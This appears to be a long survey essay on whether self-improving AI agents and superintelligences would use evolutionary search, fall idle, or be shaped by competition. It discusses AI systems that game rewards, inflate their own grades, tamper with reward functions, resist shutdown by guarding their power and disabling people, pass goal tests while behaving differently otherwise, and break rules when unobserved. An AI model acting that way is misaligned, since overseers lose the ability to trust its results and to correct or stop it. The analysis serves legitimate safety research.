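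A population could also help by reaching the same result with fewer programs. Hill Sampling's best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 programs, or 7,168 in total. ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported almost the same result after only 150. The comparison isn't fair, because ShinkaEvolve had expert hints and different models, and Beck and colleagues weren't trying to keep the number of programs low. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and the baselines the same prompts and counted programs instead of dollars, the baselines still did well.

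Running seven thousand trials is practical when each takes a few seconds. If each trial meant training a large model for a week, running them one after another would take more than 130 years. An AI system improving its own training would then have good reason to use any method that reduced the number of trials, whether that was a population, a better memory of past failures or a theory that predicted the results.

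## Self-improving agents that redesign their own search

In most of the program searches described so far, people decided whether to keep a population of competing programs. A few agents built in 2026 can rewrite the code that controls their own search, which leaves part of that decision to them. If such an agent started with a single line of programs and added competing lines, this would give some support to Menezes's suggestion that a designed intelligence might start an evolutionary process.

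Agents that search for programs already keep rival programs for the task they are working on, whether or not the agents themselves improve. An agent could also keep rival versions of itself. Only this would be selection among self-improving systems, and so far people have given agents much less freedom over it.

### AIDE² and its two loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent receives working code, a way to measure the code's quality and a fixed sum of money. It keeps editing the code until the money runs out. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code and runs the new version on the same set of tasks. The tasks involve training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and designing harnesses for other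 agents.

The research agent sees a public score while it works. Afterward, the system tests its chosen solution on hidden data, and the average of these hidden scores is the agent's grade. The outer loop always rewrites the agent with the highest grade so far, so it uses single-line selection. People set this rule, and rewrites can't change it, but they can change how the research agent chooses among its own attempts, because that is part of its code.

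The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7, inside a harness that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, between steps 2 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' own agent on the same tasks. In two further runs, the outer loop accepted two and four rewrites.

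The accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average. Differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been lucky. To see whether the gains carried over to other tasks, Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents on four benchmarks that the loop had never used:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
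| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Engineers' agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four. It clearly beat the engineers' agent on programming contests, but its leads on machine learning competitions and research code could easily be due to chance. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, helped on programming contests and made no clear difference elsewhere. The weather result comes from one task and three runs per agent. Both improved agents found almost the same solution every time, while each of the other two found a comparable one at most once.

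These results are better than some earlier ones. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic changes to a harness did not consistently beat giving the agent more computation on each task, and carried over poorly to new tasks. However, the equal budgets in the AIDE² comparison cover only what each agent uses on a task, not the eight days of search that produced the better agent.

A loop that selects agents by score could also favour agents that exploit the score. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the agents write faster code for graphics processors, a kind of task the loop had not used, and then running that code in real training. They counted a result as reward hacking if the code was faster when tested alone but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 39 percent after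 step 47 and 32 percent for the final agent. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39 percent, but there were only 38 cases, so it differed from the final agent by about three cases.

Hiding the grade may have helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade beat the incumbent on the public score but not on the hidden one. An outer loop that used the public score could have accepted some of them.

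### From one line of programs to five

The starting agent was greedy, always editing its highest-scoring program. On one contest task, nearly all of its first 60 programs descended from a single draft. The final agent gives each program one of five strategy labels, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and a new program inherits its parent's label. At each step the agent picks a strategy and edits the best program with that label. This lets it develop up to five lines of programs at once, which makes it a small population search.

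A bandit algorithm usually picks the strategy. Such algorithms take their name from slot machines, where a gambler has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best and others that might pay better. The agent uses one called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each option a value of

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of tries so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. Suppose that after 20 tries the conservative strategy has averaged 0.70 over 12 of them and the aggressive one has averaged 0.55 over 2. Their values are about 1.41 and 2.28, so UCB1 picks the aggressive strategy, because two tries say little about how good it is.

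In 30 percent of steps, the agent instead picks a strategy at random, favoring those whose best program scores highly. Every five steps, it also forks by taking the best program overall and developing it under a different strategy. When a leading line of work stalls, forking lets the agent try a new approach without giving up a strong program.

An agent that began with greedy search ended up maintaining several lines of search without being told to. That fits the argument for populations, but the search rule wasn't the only thing that changed. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically between 7 and 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components account for the gains.

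At least one component of the final agent, a rule meant to stop it from choosing a program with a lucky score, never changed which program the agent chose in the benchmark runs. In biology, a neutral mutation can spread because it sits close to a useful one, and the bandit may have spread for the same reason. Restoring greedy search in the final agent would test this, but Srikanth and colleagues report no such run.

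The outer loop also rejected many ideas about how to search. These are some examples from all three runs:

| Rejected proposal | Its grade | Incumbent's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Populations on separate islands, with migration and crossover | 0.685 | 0.706 |
| Tournaments in which a language model compares programs in pairs | 0.654 | 0.744 |
| Deciding when to restart instead of refining | 0.666 | 0.744 |
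| More exploration when progress stalls | 0.704 | 0.744 |
| Using descendants' results to choose parents | 0.750 | 0.754 |

The proposal most like textbook evolution, with islands and crossover, lost to an incumbent that was barely better than the starting agent. One reason may be the limited number of programs. If an agent is limited to 60 and divides them among four islands, each island gets only 15, which may be too few to develop anything worth exchanging. The proposal to judge parents by their descendants, which is similar to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method, did about as well as the incumbent.

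This is weak evidence against those methods, because each grade measures only one implementation. A first attempt at islands might have needed a second change, such as less frequent migration, to improve results, but the outer loop would still have dropped it. The final agent's own search was designed to avoid this weakness of single-line selection.

### Whether the better agent is a better improver

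In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent did every rewrite. The research agent got better at research but never worked on its own code. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursion.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether the better research agent was also better at improving agents. They compared the agent from step 47 with the engineers' agent, putting each in charge of the outer loop. Each worked on the same research agent, also the one from step 47, for 50 steps in three runs. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent took about 40.

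They call the result inconclusive, and three runs with each agent could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three runs with the improved agent had finished ahead of the other three, that order would occur by chance one time in 20. The similar endpoints might also mean that the grade is hard to raise much above 0.78 with either agent. The number of steps would then be the better measure. It is also more relevant to Sunehag's criterion, which is whether a successor can make a comparable improvement with less work.

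The test compares the improved agent with the agent that wrote its rewrites, which is a demanding standard. It doesn't show whether the accepted rewrites made the research agent a better improver than it was at the start. Finding that out would require running the starting agent in the outer loop too. If the starting agent did much worse than the engineers' agent, a tie between the improved agent and the engineers' agent would be evidence of progress.

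### An agent that edits its own evolution

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, started with a population of programs and let the agent decide how to use it. Their system, built at Huawei, gets 100 attempts at each task. At first, it chooses parents with odds based on their scores and keeps the highest-scoring programs. The agent decides how many attempts to make before reviewing the results. It can then rewrite any part of itself, including how it chooses parents, which programs survive, its memory, its tools and its main loop. It can't change the official scorer or the limit of 100 attempts.

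Across 21 tasks, the agent revised itself 2 to 22 times per task, with a median of 11. It changed how it chose parents on 19 tasks and which programs survived on 10, and it added ways of combining programs on 14. Some of these changes favoured the leading program and others spread the effort more widely, and both kinds often occurred in the same run.

One task was to plan a route for a cleaning robot. The agent worked out that its rule picked the best program as a parent only about 27 percent of the time, and it raised this to about 58 percent. It then noticed that six of the next eight attempts had used a leading program that was no longer yielding improvements, and that all six had produced worse programs. So it made recently used parents less likely to be picked, and the next batch of attempts ended a plateau. The final program had three ancestors that scored worse than their own parents,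 a pattern that also appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

On a box-stacking task, the agent found that all the large gains from redesigning a program had come from parent programs of at most about 27 kilobytes. Its survival rule had been removing these compact programs because they scored lower, so the agent began to protect the best of them. The record on that task eventually came from small refinements to the main line, so the finding is weaker support for keeping lower-scoring variants than it first appears.

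On circle packing, the agent went in the opposite direction. It had been storing only programs, some of which gave slightly different arrangements each time they ran. It extracted the best arrangement of circles, checked it, and gave its exact coordinates to every later attempt as a result to preserve. This ended a run of 17 attempts without improvement and raised the sum of radii from 2.6287 to 2.6353. Building every attempt on the best known solution is close to single-line selection.

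An agent that designs its own selection can also make mistakes. On one task it wrote a survival rule that kept the five weakest programs and dropped the strongest. It found the mistake in its own records and brought back a discarded program, which became an ancestor of the final winner. On another task, the agent never noticed a sign error that Ahmed and colleagues found.

Organon averaged 2,479 points on ten programming contest tasks and came first on all of them. EvoX, which can also change how it chooses parents, averaged 2,056 with the same model and the same number of attempts, and ShinkaEvolve averaged 2,008. Organon also produced the fastest code on three of four tasks for graphics processors, but it did slightly worse than the other two systems on circle packing and another geometric problem.

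These scores don't show that redesigning the search helped. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task and didn't test a version of the agent with revisions switched off, and they say they can't tell from their records what any single revision contributed. Counting attempts also favours Organon, because the extra tests and repairs it gave itself don't count as attempts. On seven tasks it made no progress until its first revision, but that revision always came by the eighth attempt, so nobody knows what the original design would have achieved with more attempts.

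Organon has a population of programs for the task but only one agent, which diagnoses a problem, replaces part of itself and carries on. The agent withdrew or reversed earlier revisions on 12 of the 21 tasks, so it did use trial and error on itself. It was free to invent almost any search for the programs, but it had no rival versions of itself to choose among.

### Who chooses among the agents

When a system keeps a population of agents, people have usually written the rule for choosing among them. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes agents that improve methods for training models. The system picks parents for new agents from an archive, based on their scores and number of children, and the agents can't change that rule or the scoring. *SelfSearch* (2026) runs several lines of agents that revise their own code, but they can't edit the loop that produces each generation.

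Hyperagents are a partial exception. As *Beneath the Surface* (2026) explains, they may revise how they choose parents, while the evaluator stays fixed. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the latest agent decide which agents in the archive to build on. The agents gradually concentrated on promising parents while still trying others, which worked better than choosing at random, but a rule written by people produced good agents more consistently. The agents could have built only on the best one each time but didn't, which is some evidence that keeping a population is useful. However, people gave them the archive, so they never had to decide whether to create one.

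Variants of an agent don't have to compete. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes making several changes to the same agent separately, reading the resulting code, and merging the compatible changes. The method doesn't use task scores to decide which changes to keep.

### Models that already know about evolution

The training data of the language models behind these agents almost certainly included material on evolutionary search. The rejected proposals in AIDE² match methods from the research literature, including island populations from the 1980s, tournament selection, which researchers were analysing by 1991, and UCB1, from 2002. When Claude suggests such a method, it may simply be reproducing what people have found useful.

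The same thing happened with an earlier model, GPT-4. In STOP, a system that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program that improves other programs receives its own code to improve. The first version asked the model for several candidates and kept the best. GPT-4 proposed replacements based on genetic algorithms, beam search and simulated annealing. According to *Dalek*, average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

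These proposals are therefore poor evidence that any advanced intelligence would arrive at evolution by itself. Their test results are more informative, since even a textbook method still has to score higher. By that standard, AIDE² provides modest support for maintaining a few separate lineages of programs, and slight evidence against full island populations on a small budget. Either finding could change with a larger budget or a better implementation.

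A model may also know about evolutionary search without using it. Ahmed and colleagues describe SwarmResearch, a system in which one agent divides the work among separate branches of a search. The agent gave nearly all the effort to the leading branches, and prompts designed to correct this didn't help much. Agents seem more likely to maintain variety when they write down a rule for it and can check the rule against their results, as they could in AIDE² and Organon.

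AIDE² also counts against the claim that self-improvement needs a population of agents. Its research agent started well below the engineers' agent and surpassed it through seven changes, with only one version kept at a time. But people wrote the rewriting agent and the outer rule, so a fairer test of what an agent would choose would start with one agent and also give it control over the outer loop. The test would show whether the agent created rivals to itself or spent the same money on testing one change at a time.

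## Whether a designed intelligence would fall idle or start evolution

An agent with full control over its own improvement could also change what it counts as an improvement. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed system would eventually do this and then stop acting, and that intelligence can therefore last only within an evolutionary process.

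Campbell thought that selection was necessary for finding improvements, whereas Menezes thinks it is necessary for keeping an intelligent system active at all. Menezes also thinks that only natural selection would work, because the system could tamper with any score that somebody had written.

### An idle superintelligence

Menezes's argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to maximise a utility function.
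2. In a designed system, the designer chooses this function, and either the function or the means of consulting it is part of the system's own program.
3. A superintelligence can get round any protection that people put on the function.
4. Its best move is then to replace the function with one that gives the highest possible value whatever happens.

After that move, no action can raise the system's utility, so it does nothing. Menezes thinks evolved systems are different because nobody wrote their utility function. Their implicit goal is the persistence of their own kind, and evolution removes variants that fail at it. A neural network trained by gradient descent counts as designed, because persistence is not its basic goal.

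Menezes illustrates this with a sliding puzzle that has eight numbered tiles in a nine-cell grid. After n moves, the utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they aren't. The example starts two moves from the solution, so the best possible result is 98. Menezes then allows one more kind of move, which replaces the utility function with one that is infinite for every arrangement. Infinity is greater than 98, so the program makes that move and leaves the tiles where they are.

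The third premise is weaker than it looks. Menezes says a superintelligence can, by definition, defeat human protections, but the definition requires only that it greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. For example, a perfect chess player with only a king left can't beat a beginner.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also expects barriers to self-modification to fail, because a powerful system would treat them as problems to solve. But this reasoning applies only when getting past the barrier serves the system's goals, so Menezes's argument needs the fourth premise even if the third is true.

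### Which function judges the change

The value of 98 for solving the puzzle comes from the original function, but the value of infinity for doing nothing comes from its replacement. Under the original function, if the program does nothing, the tiles never get into order, so the value is 0 at the start and falls with every move. A program that used the original function for both options would solve the puzzle, because 98 is more than 0.

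*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three types of agent by how they judge a change to their own utility function. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent gets 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, wins half its games, and values each game at nine tenths of the one before. Its future is then worth

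0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5 × 10 = 5

After replacing its function, it would have no reason to play well and might win one game in 100. The three types of agent would value the two options as follows:

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, as if its way of playing could not change | 5 | 5 |
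| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for the effect on its play | 5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, as Menezes predicts. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because it foresees that it would lose nearly all its games if it made the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only modify itself in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do and that its utility function doesn't reward or punish modification itself.

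So the fourth premise is true of hedonistic agents but not realistic ones. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) had already argued, less formally, that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. One of its examples is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it used to value, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

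Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding time during which its stored value is zero. The function might take up so much memory that it is worth deleting a part that will never be used. Or the system might adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to others to deter attacks. None of these is a general reason for a system to make itself satisfied with everything.

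Everitt and colleagues' proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show how much depends on this. Suppose an agent sometimes settles for a choice whose value is up to 0.01 below the best, on a scale where a perfect future is worth 10. If it discounts each step by a tenth, a loss of 0.1 that begins 22 steps later counts for only about 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a modification that leads to it. In the worst case, the loss at step t is

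0.01 / 0.9^(t − 1)

up to a maximum of 10. The loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 nothing of value is left. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals doesn't deteriorate in this way.

This is a bound on what could happen, not a forecast. It assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at every step and that nobody corrects it. But it shows that a single designed system's goals can drift without selection, and that a realistic way of judging changes fully protects an agent only if the agent never makes mistakes.

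### Faking the evidence

An agent can also keep its utility function but falsify the function's inputs. The realistic chess agent wouldn't replace its function, but if that function adds up reported rewards, the agent might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains through electrodes.

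Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this using an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite whatever its senses report. Three of the four agents they consider use the box. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum. The goal-seeking agent shows itself evidence that it has reached its goal, if this is quicker than reaching it. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself predictable observations. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because it learns little from observations it has made up.

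Ring and Orseau also calculate how confident the reward-seeking agent must be that the box works. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent expects an average of r without the box, and it gives the box a probability p of being real. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since the agent might do perfectly in a world without a box. Using it is therefore better once

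p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would use the box by the time it was two-thirds sure. One that expects 0.9 might wait until it was about 91 percent sure.

A safe agent therefore needs a utility function about the world as well as a realistic way of judging changes. Omohundro's chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing and just increase the number directly. A goal of winning games doesn't have this flaw. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility over the agent's model of its environment. The model then has to be accurate, though an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems, since it might kill itself by mistaking a pistol for a harmless tool.

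Even a system that fakes its rewards may not become inert. Ring and Orseau next let the environment change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can then lose its perfect rewards if something replaces its program. In a simplified case where the only possible replacement is a program that always gets zero reward, the agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Everitt and colleagues likewise think a self-deluded agent might care only about surviving, although it might also not mind being shut down.

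The difference depends on what the new utility function includes. In Menezes's version, every state has infinite value, so if being switched off counts as a state, the system has no reason to resist it. But if the system gets a reward of 1 for each step it runs, and nothing once it is switched off, a thousand steps are worth more than ten. It would then have reason to guard its power supply, and perhaps to disable anyone who might restore the old function. Such a system would try to persist without having evolved. So would Omohundro's chess robot, even with its original goal, because it can't win games while it is switched off. Menezes sees no reason to expect designed systems to try to persist.

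### Systems trained on reward

The best reply for Menezes is that real AI systems may not be realistic agents with goals about the world. Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning on a reward signal rather than writing its goals as a formula, and nobody can yet tell from its weights how it would judge a change to itself. If it turned out to seek reward for its own sake, the proof about realistic agents wouldn't apply to it.

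Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent designed to maximise observed reward may have a reason to tamper with its reward function. In their example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area on a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The agent can correct this error by visiting a user on the grid, and two other squares switch whether rocks or diamonds add to its reward or subtract from it.

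The standard agent switches both rewards on and collects everything. A second agent judges the future by its current reward function and plans for how a change to that function would affect its behaviour. It avoids the user and collects only rocks, preserving a goal that is wrong. A third agent also judges by its current function but plans as though that function would never change. It neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

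The standard agent tampers with its rewards but keeps working, because the switches don't let it get reward for an empty goal area. Tampering would make it idle only if it could give itself the maximum reward directly.

Training a system on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. It might come to care about its tasks, its score, or neither in any stable way. A system that never had the chance to control its score during training would not have learned to do so from experience, though a very capable one might work out how.

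Small language models learn to exploit such a chance. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to judge whether film reviews were positive, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded its own answers but the reward came from an outside measure. In a third, it did not grade itself.

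On summaries, the 8-billion-weight model that set its own reward soon graded itself at about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. That second gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.

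The result supports part of Menezes's argument. Africa and Ting say the 8-billion-weight model mostly abandoned its tasks when it could set its own reward. The 7-billion-weight model, however, still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can do both at once. The researchers gave both models direct control over their reward, so neither had to discover that it could change the reward or decide whether to do so. Training then reinforced high grades because they brought more reward. The experiment doesn't show how a much more capable system would judge a change to its own goals.

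Taking the grade out of the model's control removed the extra inflation. Menezes would expect a superintelligence to regain that control. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether people deploy them.

### Whether evolution prevents idleness

Menezes's argument also requires evolved minds to remain active, which doesn't follow from his other premises. Evolution favours whatever persists, but individual people mostly pursue things like food, company and status. If replacing one's goals were always the best move, an evolved superintelligence that could rewrite its own hunger and boredom would do so, just as a designed one would.

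Selection could act against idleness only after it appeared. If some members of a population made themselves permanently content and stopped reproducing, the others would leave more descendants. Tomasik (2014) therefore thinks evolution makes organisms avoid faking their reward signals. He also suggests, speculatively, that agents may avoid it without further selection, either because they don't know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. A lone evolved superintelligence would have no rivals to replace it if it fell idle. So on Menezes's premises, a competing population might stay active, but having evolved wouldn't by itself keep any one system working.

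Like natural selection, single-line selection can remove idle systems. Suppose a rewrite in AIDE² made the research agent give itself perfect marks and stop editing its code. The agent would score low on hidden data, so the outer loop would keep the previous version.

Menezes can reply that a superintelligence would find the hidden grade and change it. Natural selection does differ in having no grade to change, but it favours useful work only where that work helps a system persist. Menezes accepts this, and expects evolved superintelligences to be impossible to control and dangerous to people.

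### Why a designed system might start evolution

Menezes ends by suggesting that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it learned to change its own utility function. The protection limit is Menezes's term for the intelligence needed to defeat the best human safeguards. Below this limit, a superintelligence is still active and can do harm. Better protection prolongs that period and makes it more likely that evolution starts first. Menezes therefore concludes, paradoxically, that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

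This argument is about timing. Suppose the system has an 18 percent chance each year of breaking its protection and a 2 percent chance of starting evolution. Evolution then comes first about one time in ten. If better protection cuts the 18 percent to 2, evolution comes first about half the time. But if the chance of starting evolution is zero, protection makes no difference to that risk. Menezes says the absolute probability of starting evolution seems impossible to estimate, and gives no motive that would make it more than negligible.

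Some of the extra danger has nothing to do with evolution, because a system that keeps working can do more harm than one that has stopped. If the system is realistic, it would not try to replace its utility function even without protection, so protecting that function doesn't keep the system active longer, and the paradox disappears.

A realistic system would also have good reason not to let its variants compete freely. Their goals might change, and competition would favor the variants that spread best. Suppose open competition would produce a successor three times as effective as any the system could design, but with only a 20 percent chance of keeping the original goal. If a successor with another goal is worth nothing to the system, the competition has an expected value of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a designed successor that certainly keeps the goal. Competition would be the better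 choice only if the chance of keeping the goal were above one in three. That threshold would be higher still if a successor with different goals might turn against the system that made it.

Preserving its goals is a reason for a system to avoid open competition, but other reasons can outweigh it. A system that had run out of ideas, or that expected to fail without a much stronger successor, might accept the risk that the winner wouldn't share its goals. Designing a successor also carries some risk, because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does.

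Competition can also improve agents by exposing their mistakes. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. Rivals can profit from such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only once a competitor is exploiting them. A system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so it has less reason to create real rivals.

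A system could still run a controlled search. For example, it could make a thousand versions of its memory software, test them in isolation, install the best and delete the others. This example is generate and test, but a population search can be controlled in the same way. Memory software has no goals of its own, so the search needn't endanger the system's goals. Even when the variants are whole agents, the system can decide which ones to copy, test them for changed goals and stop the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are controlled searches of this kind, in which people choose how variants are scored.

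In an open competition, the variants have their own resources and can copy themselves without permission. The system that started the competition can no longer decide what counts as success, and may be unable to stop it. Menezes's claim requires this kind of competition, which is natural selection. If a self-improving system chose to run a population search, as Organon does for its programs, that wouldn't show that a designed intelligence tends to start evolution in Menezes's sense.

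A controlled search can still become an open one by mistake. More capable variants are harder to contain, and a test for changed goals can miss a variant that behaves well only during the test. A careful system would probably avoid searching among whole agents if it could improve their parts separately. The type of agent that Everitt and colleagues call ignorant would not take this precaution, because it doesn't foresee how changing itself will affect its later actions.

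Some goals might also favour open competition. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a delusion box, so it is the least likely of their four agents to fall idle. It looks for observations it can't predict, and a world full of evolving programs might supply many. But it has to survive to keep learning, so it would have reason to study that world from a safe distance.

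## Selection among AI systems that nobody chose

Competition among AI systems could begin even if a careful system avoided starting an open competition among its own variants. Companies, governments and hobbyists already build many AI systems, copy some of them widely and abandon others. This could amount to selection even if no person or machine plans it, and the claim that selection is inevitable depends on that possibility.

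The claim belongs to a broader dispute about how to explain the future. The future may turn out as it does because some capable agent wanted it that way, or because competition favoured a result nobody wanted, as herbicide favours resistant weeds. Intentions explain a great deal, since people who want a bridge usually get one, but many species, customs and firms are common today only because they outlasted the alternatives. Which explanation suits a world with advanced AI depends largely on whether one agent takes control or many keep competing.

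### Copying without mistakes

A superintelligence might end selection by preventing its copies from changing. It would have little use for random mutations, because it could design improvements itself, and a mutated copy might work against its goals. Ordinary error correction would protect against mutations using very few resources.

Suppose the system calculates a 256-bit checksum, a number that depends on every part of its code and takes up only 32 bytes. Before running a copy, it calculates the copy's checksum and compares the two. A random change to the copy's code makes its checksum practically random, so the chance of a match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the system made a billion damaged copies every second for 14 billion years, the chance that even one would pass the check would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

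Living cells also correct copying errors, but less thoroughly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one mutation per 10 billion base pairs copied. At that rate, copying the human genome, which is about three billion base pairs long, would introduce up to 0.3 mutations on average, which is plenty for evolution.

The program that does the checking could also fail. *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a LessWrong post about controlling autonomous AI, describes a regress in which every corrector needs another corrector. It also mentions redundancy as a simple answer. If three independent checkers each miss an error one time in a million, and the system goes by the majority, an error gets through only about three times in a trillion. Redundancy can therefore make the risk too small to matter, though never zero.

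A more serious objection is that a checksum protects only a fixed code. A redesigned successor is supposed to differ from its parent, so it would always fail the check. The system would have to judge whether the successor still had the same goals, which is much harder. If each redesign had a 1 percent chance of changing the goals, the chance that they had changed would be about 3 percent after three redesigns and about 63 percent after a hundred.

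A superintelligence might therefore redesign itself only a few times before spreading, then make millions of exact copies. That would leave very little variation for selection to act on. But the superintelligence would also have to stop improving at some point, so this scenario is a poor model of a system that keeps improving itself.

### One dominant agent or many

Error correction keeps one system's copies alike, but it doesn't affect systems that other people build. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that avoiding some bad outcomes of unguided evolution might require controlling evolution itself, and that only a singleton could do this. A singleton is a single agency at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge. It could be a superintelligence or a world government. Selection ends only when something controls what gets copied, so a very intelligent system without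 that control would still face competition.

A world with a few superintelligences would be an intermediate case. If each made only exact copies of itself, selection could act on the differences between them but would soon run out of variation, as it did when type C took over the population of 1,000 programs in the earlier example. The systems might also agree to stop competing. With so few of them, the outcome could depend more on strategy or luck than on anything like evolution.

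Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to become less important as intelligence increases. People already control the breeding of their livestock and, increasingly, the development of their technologies. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligence would submit to blind selection when it could plan its own development. This is a good reason to think that a lone superintelligence wouldn't, but it is less convincing for several superintelligences that can't make binding agreements. For example, ten developers who each plan ahead might all prefer to test every new system for six months, yet all end up testing for one month because customers go to whoever releases first.

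### Why competition might favour selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition of this kind will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do. The first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces that hold back will lose to those that don't. The second is that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

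Much of the argument depends on competition favoring agents with fewer restrictions. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, and they can also break the law. They may rarely do so, but they will do better whenever it is profitable and nobody notices. Customers and investors then move to the rival, and other companies copy its agents. Hendrycks adds that making some AI systems safe would not prevent this, because less scrupulous systems could outcompete them.

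*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which includes a later summary of the argument, counts any trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, whatever the motive. Helping engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors would count, even if the AI were only doing what the engineers asked. This definition makes the premise about selfishness easier to satisfy but less alarming, since a trait can be selfish in this sense without making a system resist being switched off.

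Hendrycks also points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI generations could be extremely short. Suppose 1 percent of systems have a trait that gives them a 10 percent advantage in each generation. After 10 generations, about 2.6 percent have it, and after 100 generations more than 99 percent do. If a generation means a new large model every six months, 100 generations take 50 years. If it means a new set of instructions or a rewritten harness every hour, 100 generations take about four days. Selection could therefore change the software around models long before it had much effect on the models.

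### Breeding or nature

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, differences in fitness and inheritance, but they dispute that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has mostly produced gentle, obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, which makes aggression lower a dog's fitness. They argue that selection produces selfishness when it is blind, and that Hendrycks relies on the broad definition, Lewontin's conditions, to show that AI evolves but on the narrow one, blind selection, to predict what it will become.

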